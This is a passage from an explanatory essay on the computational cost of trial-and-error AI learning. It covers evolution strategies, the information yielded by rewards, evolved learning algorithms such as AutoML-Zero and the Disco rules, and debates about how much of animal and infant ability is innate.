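Selection wastes information when it keeps the winner and ignores how the others scored. Evolution strategies are a family of methods that use all the scores. The version in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, makes N copies of a network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies. It then updates the original weights:

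θ_new = θ + α × (1 / (N σ)) × Σ F_i ε_i

Here θ is the list of weights, ε_i is the list of random numbers added to copy i, σ sets the size of the noise, F_i is copy i's score and α sets the size of the step. The update moves the weights toward the random changes in copies that score well. On average, the sum points along the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the score, so the method estimates a gradient without backpropagation.

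The estimate is noisy because each copy's score reflects all of its random changes together. Suppose the score changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights, and the program subtracts the original network's score from each F_i. With n weights and N copies, the typical error relative to the true gradient is then √((n + 1)/N). For 1,000 weights and 1,000 copies, the error is about as large as the gradient. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient takes about 100,000 copies for 1,000 weights, and about 10^11 for a billion weights.

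Those numbers assume that every weight matters independently, which is rarely true. In an example from Salimans and colleagues, a simple model receives each input twice. This doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder, and the method behaves exactly as before once the noise and step size are rescaled. The n in the formula should therefore count only the independent directions that affect the score, a number Salimans and colleagues call the effective dimension. In their experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones.

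Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies with A3C, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients, on 51 Atari games. Evolution strategies used a billion frames of each game, about three times as many as A3C, and did better on 23 games and worse on 28. The total computation was about the same, because evolution strategies needed less computation per frame without backpropagation or a second network to predict future rewards. On six simulated robot tasks, evolution strategies needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much experience as another gradient method to reach the same final performance.

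They also saved calendar time. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 80 such machines. Each machine could regenerate the others' random numbers from shared seeds, so they had to exchange only scores. Gradient methods usually exchange a number for every weight.

Evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much data, a tiny ratio compared with the 300 million for single tests. One reason the gap was so small is that the rival reinforcement learning methods, called policy gradients, didn't have the exact gradient either, because a game doesn't provide a derivative of the final score with respect to a button press. Policy gradients try random actions and use backpropagation to make the rewarded ones more likely, so their estimates are noisy too. This noise grows with the number of actions in an attempt, because it is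 unclear which actions earned the reward. The noise in evolution strategies doesn't grow with the number of actions, so Salimans and colleagues recommend them for long attempts in which actions have lasting effects and there is no good way to predict the reward early.

### Large networks and language models

Random changes to a large network use a lot of memory and slow down the chips that run it. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) reduced both problems in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* by building the random change to each table of weights from two much smaller tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the smallest version needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. With large populations, this made training billion-weight networks about a hundred times faster.

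The noise added to each weight must also shrink as the network grows. Random changes of size σ to n weights have a combined length of about σ√n. With σ = 0.01, that is 0.3 for 1,000 weights but 316 for a billion, which may be too far from the starting point to give much information about the slope there. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the average update approaches the true gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√n. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit even for some smooth functions.

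Researchers used an evolutionary method to train a small language model from random weights. All its weights were 8-bit integers, which are hard to train with backpropagation. With a population of 1,048,576, the model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unseen text. A transformer (the usual design for language models) with the same number of layers and the same width needed 3.58 bits after ordinary gradient training with the same amount of text per step. But the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two did much worse on the same text.

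This is one of the few direct measurements of the penalty for learning language without backpropagation. A transformer of that size has roughly five million weights, so the penalty was far below one evaluation per weight. However, the two models had different designs, and engineers usually train transformers with a better optimiser than the plain one used here. Both models were also poor by current standards, since large language models need less than one bit per byte. This experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would stay near 180 for a capable model.

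Evolution strategies do much better when they start from a trained language model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight in models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies of the model at each step. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 107 from 25, 4 and 7. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a model with three billion weights from 10% to 60.5%, while the better of two versions of GRPO raised it to 32.5%. GRPO is a common policy gradient method that samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Evolution strategies scored higher than GRPO on all seven models tested, though for one small model the margin was only 16.8% to 14.5%.

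If all three billion weights had mattered independently, the noise in each update would have been about 10,000 times as large as the gradient. The success of 30 copies therefore suggests that the effective dimension of the task was small. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger pretrained models need smaller populations, which also supports this. Gradient training on text had already produced most of the abilities the task required, so the evolution strategy only had to adjust them.

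Ba and colleagues also compared the two methods with equal computation, and the result was less one-sided. On average, GRPO improved accuracy on a single attempt more. Evolution strategies were better at producing at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. In 15 of one set of 18 comparisons, GRPO left the model worse on both of these measures than before training. This is probably because GRPO concentrates on a few successful ways of answering, while random changes to the weights preserve more variety.

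Training with evolution strategies may damage a model's other abilities. Noise in directions that don't affect the training task still moves the weights, and some of those weights may matter for other tasks. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models lost earlier abilities during such training. Ba and colleagues found that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings, even though the weights moved a long way. They attribute the previously reported losses to repeated training on too little data.

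Evolution strategies are most competitive when the exact gradient is unavailable or awkward to compute. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them, for example, because its training goal compares two outputs, a model's answer and its judgement about that answer. Limited memory can also favour them, since backpropagation has to store intermediate results. Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a model with 14 billion weights on hardware where GRPO would have run out of memory. Their method beat GRPO on several of their other models, but only matched it on the widely used Qwen transformers.

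### Information per trial

A gradient can contain a billion numbers without containing a billion separate facts about the task. Backpropagation works out how each weight affected a result, but what the learner finds out about the right behaviour depends on the feedback. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the learner hears only "pass" or "fail", the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

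H(p) is one bit when p is one half, and less otherwise, because the learner gains little information from a result it could have predicted. When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, H(p) is about 0.011 bits, so a thousand attempts provide about 11 bits. In the human example of Hledík and colleagues, natural selection was limited to 0.06 bits per individual, about as much as a test that one attempt in 140 passes would provide.

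A beginner facing a hard task may have so small a p that it never succeeds. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described such a case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had worked there on a program meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and rewards were too rare for it to learn. Developers now train such programs successfully, but they start with a language model.

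Predicting text provides far more information. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual next token. A model that gave that token a probability of p gains −log₂ p bits. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens gains 16.6 bits from the first one. If it instead guessed the token and received only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, it would gain about 0.00018 bits per guess, roughly 90,000 times less.

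The advantage shrinks as the model improves and predicts the text better. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information gained at no more than 16 bits per token early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a model may also have to generate thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. Thinking Machines estimates that it then absorbs about a thousandth as much information per token as it would from training on examples with known answers.

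If reinforcement learning supplies as little information as this estimate implies, a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this. In one experiment, a language model with eight billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Training three million added weights worked as well as training the whole model. This result fits the estimate, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model learned.

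By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, gained at most 5.3 million bits from the 5.3 million attempts it made during reinforcement learning. At 3 bits per token, a language model gains that much from fewer than two million tokens, perhaps a dozen novels. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Patel.

Yet a short period of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that calls itself speculative, suggests that this is because a reward directly measures success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task. The post points out that training a model to predict every token of its own successful answers supplies more bits but usually works less well than rewarding success.

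That explanation applies to a model already close to solving the task. The post agrees with Patel that the model must first succeed at a reasonable rate, and that rewards alone carry far too little information to teach a language from scratch. So the kind of feedback matters as much to the argument from slowness as the use of gradients. A network that learns with gradients may still need an enormous number of trials if it starts with random weights and receives only rare rewards.

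### Where gradients do not help

Backpropagation requires a system in which small changes to the weights produce small, calculable changes in the error. Programs made of instructions, like those in Friedberg's experiments, don't have this property, because there is no instruction slightly different from AND. A pass-or-fail test has a similar problem even when the weights can vary smoothly. Suppose a network passes only if one weight is above 0, and that weight is −0.1. Raising it slightly doesn't change the result, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show which way to change the weight.

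Evolution strategies can sometimes get past such a step. With noise of size 0.1, about 16% of the copies would pass. All of these would have a higher value for that weight, so the update would raise it. But if the weight started at −1, practically no copy would pass and the method would learn nothing. Engineers usually avoid the problem by replacing the pass-or-fail test with a smooth measure, such as the probability the network assigns to the right answer. This requires knowing the right answers or having data that contains them.

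Even when the error is smooth, its gradient may not provide useful guidance. With Valiant's parity functions, a nearly right set of variables scores no better than a wrong one, so a network that starts from random weights gets almost no indication of which variables to use. Ordinary gradient training can fail here for much the same reason as selection. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current weights, and small improvements don't always lead to a good solution.

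But a system can learn a lot even when rewards are rare. Thinking Machines notes that its figure of one bit per attempt may apply only to policy gradients. Some reinforcement learning systems also learn to predict what they will observe next, so every observation gives them an error to backpropagate, much as every token does for a language model. A robot that learns this way may open 50 drawers in search of a key without earning a reward, but from each drawer it can learn how handles work, what drawers contain and where the key is not. It still has to find out which of its predictions help it find the key.

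## Evolving a learner instead of a finished mind

A search can look for a program that already has the abilities people want, or for one that learns them from experience. A program that learns can be much smaller. Backpropagation takes a few lines of code, yet networks trained with it end up with billions of useful weights. A search for those few lines might need far fewer trials than a search for the weights. But the only way to judge a learner is to let it learn, so each trial takes more computation.

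### Outer and inner loops

A search for a learner has two loops. In the inner loop, a single learner changes through its own experience. The outer loop compares learners and alters how later ones learn. On Earth, evolution was the outer loop, and each animal's learning during its lifetime was the inner loop. Turing's child machine would have had the same two loops, with an experimenter in place of evolution.

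Suppose an outer loop tests 1,000 learners and each learns from 10,000 examples. The inner loops process ten million examples, but the outer loop receives only 1,000 scores. Nearly all the computation goes into training the learners, and what each one learned is discarded with it.

Researchers can choose how much of the learner to leave for the outer loop to find. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes MAML, in which the outer loop looks for starting weights from which ordinary gradient training can quickly learn any of a group of tasks. In other experiments it describes, the outer loop trains a recurrent network, whose signals feed back into it so that earlier inputs affect later responses. The weights then stay fixed, and the network learns a new task through changes in those signals.

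### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could help evolution indirectly, even though animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes. Biologists now call this the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan tested the idea in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), using what they believed was the first computer simulation of it.

Each of their organisms had a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. A gene could be 1 (connection present), 0 (connection absent) or ? (a switch that the organism sets by learning). Only one of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible networks gave any advantage. A network with 19 of its 20 connections right was no better than one with none right. If every gene were a random 1 or 0, a population of 1,000 would contain the good network about once in a thousand generations.

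Organisms with ? genes tried random switch settings during their lives and kept the settings if they hit on the good network. Those that found it sooner had more offspring. Suppose each organism can make 1,000 trials. Its chance of success then depends on its genes:

- With even one wrong gene, it never succeeds.
- With no wrong genes and 15 switches, it succeeds about 3% of the time.
- With no wrong genes and 10 switches, it succeeds about 62% of the time.
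- With no wrong genes and 5 switches, it is practically certain to succeed, after 32 trials on average.

Replacing a switch with a correct gene makes an organism likelier to succeed, or to succeed sooner. Selection can act on those differences, so learning surrounds the isolated peak with a slope. Houghton (2024) describes this in *Cooperation as well as learning* as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. The slope doesn't reach genomes with a wrong gene, but a population can find its bottom by chance. If half the genes at the start are switches and the rest are equally often right and wrong, about three organisms in 1,000 have no wrong genes. One of these organisms would learn the good network roughly every two generations.

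Hinton and Nowlan found that the population solved the problem only when its members could learn. Without learning, even a lucky discovery tends to disappear, because mating mixes the good genome with a different one and breaks up the combination. Offspring that inherit a few switches in place of correct genes can still find the network by learning.

Learning reduced the number of organisms needed, but not the total number of trials. With 1,000 trials each, 1,000 organisms can test a million networks in one generation. A program that guessed a million networks at random would have a 61% chance of finding the good one. Hinton and Nowlan called learning efficient because trying a switch setting takes far less time and energy than producing an organism. An engineer gets the same benefit only if a learning trial takes much less computation than creating and testing a new candidate.

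*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* objects that Hinton and Nowlan simulated random search and "not learning per se". Hinton and Nowlan had already replied that a better learner would only strengthen their case. They are right about most tasks, where some wrong answers are better than others, but no learner could beat random search when only one combination earns any reward. A more serious limitation is that the organism must recognise the good network when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that this ability has to evolve first. Learning can also slow genetic change, because an organism with only a few switches quickly finds the right settings, so there is little selection to replace those switches with correct genes.

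Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and unrealistic. The Baldwin effect matters a great deal if useful abilities in nature usually require many genes to be right together, but little if each correct gene already improves fitness on its own. Nobody knows how common each case is.

### AutoML-Zero

Hinton and Nowlan gave their organisms a learning method, but in *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) made evolution find one. Each candidate was a program with three parts: Setup prepared the memory, Predict produced an answer for an example, and Learn changed the memory after receiving the correct answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers chose mathematics that people typically learn by high school and left out derivatives, so evolution had to construct any gradient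 it used.

In the main experiments, every program started empty. In each cycle, the computer picked ten programs at random, copied the best one, usually with a random change, and removed the oldest program from the population. To score a program, the computer ran Predict and Learn on a series of training examples and then ran only Predict on new ones.

Good learning algorithms were extremely rare. Only one random program in ten million learned a simple linear relationship better than a standard method did, even though the researchers had fixed the program's length and allowed only the necessary operations. On other simple tasks, the proportion was as low as one in a trillion. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

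In one experiment, the number of tasks determined whether evolution produced a learner or a finished ability. The evolved programs had to reproduce the outputs of small neural networks. When there was only one task, the evolved program had the right weights written into its code. When there were many tasks, up to 100, no fixed set of weights would work because each task required different ones, and evolution produced a program that learned its weights by backpropagation. The researchers had made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs.

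In the main experiments, Predict and Learn could use 58 operations, and the task was to tell two kinds of small pictures apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a human-designed two-layer network on pairs of categories that the search had not used. After tuning, the best evolved algorithm classified 84.1% of full-sized test pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear method. It used several techniques that researchers had already invented, such as scaling every gradient to the same length. Evolution also adapted the algorithms to the amount of training data. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding random noise, which helps prevent a network from memorising its examples, but with 800 examples none of 30 runs did.

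Real and colleagues report testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. The main runs used 10,000 cores for five days, so at that speed a run would have tested between 9 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^13 programs, including duplicates whose scores the computer reused. If each core performed 10^10 FLOP per second, a run took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or a few million per program. A run could test this many programs only because each one learned for a very short time.

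People still supplied the three-part structure, the labelled pictures, the measure of success and the limits on memory and program length. The programs handled one example at a time and had no loops, which ruled out some standard techniques and meant that evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately. In a simplified version of the experiment, none of 30 runs beat a plain neural network until the researchers added several improvements to the search procedure, such as detecting duplicate programs. With all of the improvements, 53% of runs did.

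Some evolved algorithms also needed repair. An algorithm might calculate the size of its learning steps from another quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small pictures used in the search. On larger pictures, that value could be unsuitable and accuracy could drop dramatically. Someone then had to find the faulty line and replace it with an adjustable number.

### A machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning

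AutoML-Zero mostly recovered ideas that researchers already had. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the discovery of a learning rule that outperformed those written by experts. The rule is a neural network that trains other networks, called agents, to play games. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) describes the rule as a teacher. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions the agent should have had. The agent then adjusts its weights towards those targets.

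The outer loop used gradients instead of mutation and selection. It calculated how small changes to the rule would affect the rewards agents earned after learning with it. Such a loop can adjust the rule after only a short stretch of an agent's training, but it may undervalue changes whose benefits come much later.

According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a learning rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari games, ahead of earlier rules that people had designed. The score is an average over the middle half of results, on a scale that usually sets random play at 0 and a human player at 1. The rule also worked on sets of games that weren't used to discover it. A later version, Disco103, came from a more varied collection of 103 games and did better still. Oh and colleagues found that the agents' predictions anticipated large rewards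 and how uncertain their own future choices would be.

Discovering such rules can take a lot of computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that experiments of this general type can take thousands of months on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. At 10^14 FLOP per second, a thousand TPU-months is about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the training of GPT-3. Learned algorithms also often transfer poorly to new environments, so the success of the Disco rules on unfamiliar games is important evidence that the computation can be worthwhile.

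In 2026, researchers were testing how far the approach extends. Gaspard replaced the 103 human-designed games with 16 environments made from random neural networks, but it is unclear whether longer training would produce a competitive rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines what happens when an agent using Disco103 has a teammate that is also learning, a situation that did not occur while the rule was being discovered.

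Other projects use language models to propose the changes, much as AlphaEvolve does. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) modifies the code of working reinforcement learning programs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the update rule and keeps the network's architecture and the rest of the training procedure fixed. These searches start from even more human work than AutoML-Zero did.

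### Clune's case for automating the whole search

Clune proposes to automate most of what people supplied in these experiments. His "AI-generating algorithm" would find the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. His main evidence is the history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision first tried to program sight by hand, then designed detectors for edges and other features and let a program learn to use them. From about 2012, networks that also learned the features did better. Clune expects the same to happen to learning algorithms.

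Clune considers the environments the hardest part. Rewarding intelligence directly would not work at the start, because bacteria would all fail an IQ test equally badly. The search needs problems that its current learners can almost solve. Clune and his colleagues tried this with POET, a program in which simulated robots cross obstacle courses. When a robot does well enough, POET makes a slightly different course and keeps it if it is neither too easy nor too hard. POET also tests robots on courses other than their own, and some of these transfers led to much better performance after a course's original robot had stopped improving. Unlike Avida, whose researchers had to choose the intermediate tasks, POET generated its own. But it could only vary features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could not have produced robots with unrelated skills such as reading.

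Clune argues that his approach is the only one people can be sure is possible, since evolution has already produced intelligence that way, though he allows that researchers may never manage it. Evolution's success also doesn't show that researchers could get enough computation to repeat it, and intelligence may have evolved on Earth through luck. Clune acknowledges that evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation. He predicts that researchers will find shortcuts that reduce the amount by orders of magnitude, but doesn't calculate how many. He would accept a very wasteful outer loop because it would need to produce a good learner only once, and that learner could then master new problems from little data.

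### Byrnes's objection and the cost of a lifetime

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that people will write the learning algorithm themselves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He thinks automated search is best for programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as a network that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rely on a few general principles that people can understand. In his preferred analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code for training an AI system, and engineers do the work that evolution did.

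Byrnes's objection about time applies to a search that restarts every candidate from nothing. Each candidate would have to build its own understanding of the world before anyone could judge it, which Byrnes expects to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. He doubts that programmers would wait decades for an outer loop to make progress at that speed. He thinks they would look at what went wrong and think of a better design, as Turing expected his experimenter to do.

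The total computation is the number of candidates multiplied by the computation in each lifetime. The table uses hypothetical round numbers. The first row is close to the computation AutoML-Zero used per program, and the last equals Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime.

| FLOP per lifetime | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates | 10^13 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^12 | 10^19 |
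| 10^18 | 10^21 | 10^24 | 10^31 |
| 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^30 | 10^37 |

A training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the earlier extrapolation for the largest run of 2026, would be enough for only 200 lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP. An engineer could use them for 20 rounds of 10 candidates, keeping the best from each round. Each choice adds at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so the whole search gains at most 66 bits. That is enough to specify about four AutoML-Zero instructions, since each takes roughly 16 bits for its operation and three memory addresses. More computers would allow more candidates per round, but they wouldn't shorten a lifetime. If each lifetime lasted a month, 1,000 successive rounds would take 83 years.

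Engineers can reduce the computation this takes in several ways. They can test learners on small tasks and stop the poor ones early, as Real and colleagues did, although a rule that works on small tasks may fail on large ones. They can also use gradients in the outer loop, which give it far more information than one score per lifetime. Natural evolution did most of its testing on animals with tiny brains and short lives, and a machine search could likewise use long lifetimes only in its last stages.

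Byrnes also expects a learner found by automated search to run slowly. For example, a learner that consists of a neural network may have to sort a list by multiplying matrices, which is far slower than the ordinary sorting routine a programmer would use. This is a good objection to searches over network weights, but it is weaker when a language model writes the candidate learners as normal code.

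Byrnes knew of no automatically discovered learning algorithm that had achieved state-of-the-art results. The Disco rules have since achieved them for reinforcement learning in games. The rules are only a partial counterexample, because people still designed the overall training system and the games, and Oh and colleagues did not have to run a human-length lifetime to test each change.

### Fewer trials, but longer ones

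Searching for a learner weakens the premise that a machine would need about as many trials as evolution did. A learning procedure has far fewer details to get right than an adult mind, and learning can give selection a gradient to follow where it would otherwise have none. The premise that the search is out of practical reach is harder to dismiss, because it depends on the computation per trial as well as the number of trials. A million trials is tiny compared with the history of life, but a million human-length lifetimes would take 10^30 FLOP, or 5,000 times the largest training run estimated for 2026. If training runs kept growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, they would reach that size in about seven years, and the size needed for 10^13 candidates in about 19 years.

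If Byrnes is right, engineers can replace much of the outer loop by writing the learning algorithm themselves. They then need to run only one lifetime of learning, plus their failed attempts. Current AI systems are already built largely this way, since people invented both backpropagation and the transformer. How long that lifetime must be depends partly on what evolution put into the newborn brain besides a way to learn.

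## What animals and children have before they learn

Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn's brain, so a child who learns to talk in a few years starts from a very different point than a network with random weights. If most human abilities are innate, meaning present before the individual's own learning, a learning machine has to acquire much of what evolution produced. But engineers may be able to write a substitute for evolution's contribution if it was mainly a good way to learn.

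### Competence at birth

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He began with how much data neural networks needed. Engineers had used more than 10^7 labelled examples to train one program to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked a question every waking second would need about eight months to collect as many answers.

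Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador doubted that this was the main explanation, because many animals have almost no time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

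Selection often favours innate abilities. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while an otherwise identical species starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up. More of the first species will survive to reproduce. Learning has the advantage when conditions vary too quickly for genes to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

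Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but each monkey must learn to recognise particular individuals. In Zador's view, training a network therefore has to supply both what an animal inherits through evolution and what it learns itself, and "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

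This gives some support to the premise that a machine would need as many trials as evolution did, since a network with random weights lacks what a newborn animal has. But Zador also thought that artificial evolution might be much faster than natural evolution. He called humans an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Colts and spiders are therefore weak evidence of how much human language or reasoning is innate.

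### A genome too small for a wiring diagram

The capacity of the human genome, about 6 × 10^9 bits, limits how much a person can inherit through DNA. Zador put the brain at 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections. Naming one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

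That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if every letter of DNA described the brain. (Zador gives the shortfall as at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than his figures imply.)

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, contrast this with a nematode that has 302 neurons. A table with a yes or no for every pair of neurons takes 302², or about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds about 2 × 10^8 bits. The genome could therefore list every connection, and the wiring is nearly the same from one worm to the next.

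The human genome has to specify rules for growing connections instead. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador calls the limit on what the genome can pass on the genomic bottleneck, and he suspects that it helps, because only general rules fit within it. As evidence, he points out that one lungfish species has a genome 40 times as large as ours, so human DNA could have been longer. This is weak evidence, since extra DNA may carry no useful instructions, and a genome 40 times as large would still be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections.

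### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a short set of rules can carry a real ability. They used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Training went in rounds:

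1. The large network trained briefly on the task.
2. The small network trained to reproduce the large network's new weights.
3. The small network generated a complete set of weights, which replaced those in the large network for the next round.

At the end, the researchers tested a large network built entirely from the small one, before it had any training of its own. Guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

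| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers replaced 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the digit score fell to chance, so the ability depended on how the small network had arranged them. On the video game BeamRider, performance before further training remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

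The experiment moved the learning into the process that produced the network's genome but didn't reduce the amount. The finished network needed no training, but for the digits, that earlier process took 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or five million presentations. Ordinary training took about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million presentations.

An inherited head start didn't always make later learning faster either. On the photographs, the compressed network started at a higher score and then improved along the same curve as a network with random weights. A genome made for digits slightly slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothing. But a genome made for photographs reduced the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes to one. Copying all the original weights worked no better, although it transferred 92 times as many numbers.

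Compression also changed which solutions the networks found. A simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way often moved forward by tumbling or sliding on its back. The compressed versions ran normally. They also adapted faster to a 50% increase in gravity than networks that had inherited the full weights.

The experiment does not show how many generations selection would take to produce such a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradients in both loops, and they fed weights learned in one round back into the genome, which natural evolution cannot do. Their compression also fell far short of the 600,000-fold that the human brain would need by Zador's figures.

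### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Steven Byrnes, who expects people to write AI's learning algorithm themselves, objects that Zador discusses innate behaviour without distinguishing between parts of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex and striatum (together about 80%) and the cerebellum (about 10%). He thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, do not learn from scratch and are responsible for useful behaviour at birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one for running away.

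Byrnes describes a part of the brain as "learning from scratch" if it is at first no more useful to the animal than random signals would be, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. That part may still inherit a learning algorithm, a way of turning what it has learned into output, a large-scale layout, and settings such as how fast each region learns. All of this could be very complicated.

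Byrnes's definition allows some behaviour that people would normally call innate. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The rest of its brain could learn the song by trial and error, and every bird of the species might end up singing much the same song.

Part of Byrnes's case is that the cortical regions for vision, language and planning seem to use roughly the same type of circuit, which makes sense if one learning algorithm receives different inputs in different places. He also believes that the exact local connections of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells are random. Storing even one bit per cell would take eight times the capacity of the genome. If the connections are random, later stages must learn how to use the cells' signals.

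A newborn's behaviour could refute Byrnes's hypothesis only if the cortex, striatum or cerebellum produced it without having learned it, which is hard to establish. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and music also make babies stick out theirs. Babies can also learn in the womb, and a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. Even when a behaviour is real and unlearned, the brainstem may control it. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph's 2023 claim that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth.

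One commenter on the post pointed out that some neurons in the visual cortex already respond selectively to lines at particular angles in animals whose eyelids have been closed since before they could see. The cortex also contains orderly maps of the senses that are similar in distantly related species. These findings count against a cortex that begins in complete disorder, but Byrnes's hypothesis allows inherited layouts, which makes it harder to refute. He also suggests that spontaneous activity in the retina could give the cortex data to learn from before birth. The commenter eventually agreed that evolution's additions to the cortex might be shortcuts that a learning program could do without.

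Zador and Byrnes agree that animals inherit useful behaviour and that the genome contains rules for building a brain, but they disagree about whether the cortex inherits knowledge as well as a way to acquire it. Byrnes's view is more encouraging for engineers.

### Core knowledge in infants

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues argue that human infants have innate systems of core knowledge that represent objects, other agents, numbers and the geometry of their surroundings. On this view, a baby does not have to learn that a solid object moves as a connected whole, continues to exist when out of sight and cannot pass through another solid object.

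Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look, since they tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards like a drawbridge towards a hidden box. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, babies of the same age saw one doll join another behind a screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if only one doll was there than if both were.

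Five-month-old babies have had time to learn a good deal about objects, so experiments with newborns are better evidence of what babies have before they learn. Véronique Izard and colleagues reported in 2009 that babies a few days old, after hearing sequences of 4 or 12 sounds, looked longer at pictures with the same number of items as the sounds. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists behaviours that seem built into the nervous system, including recognising face-like objects before birth and, in hatchling turtles, heading for the sea.

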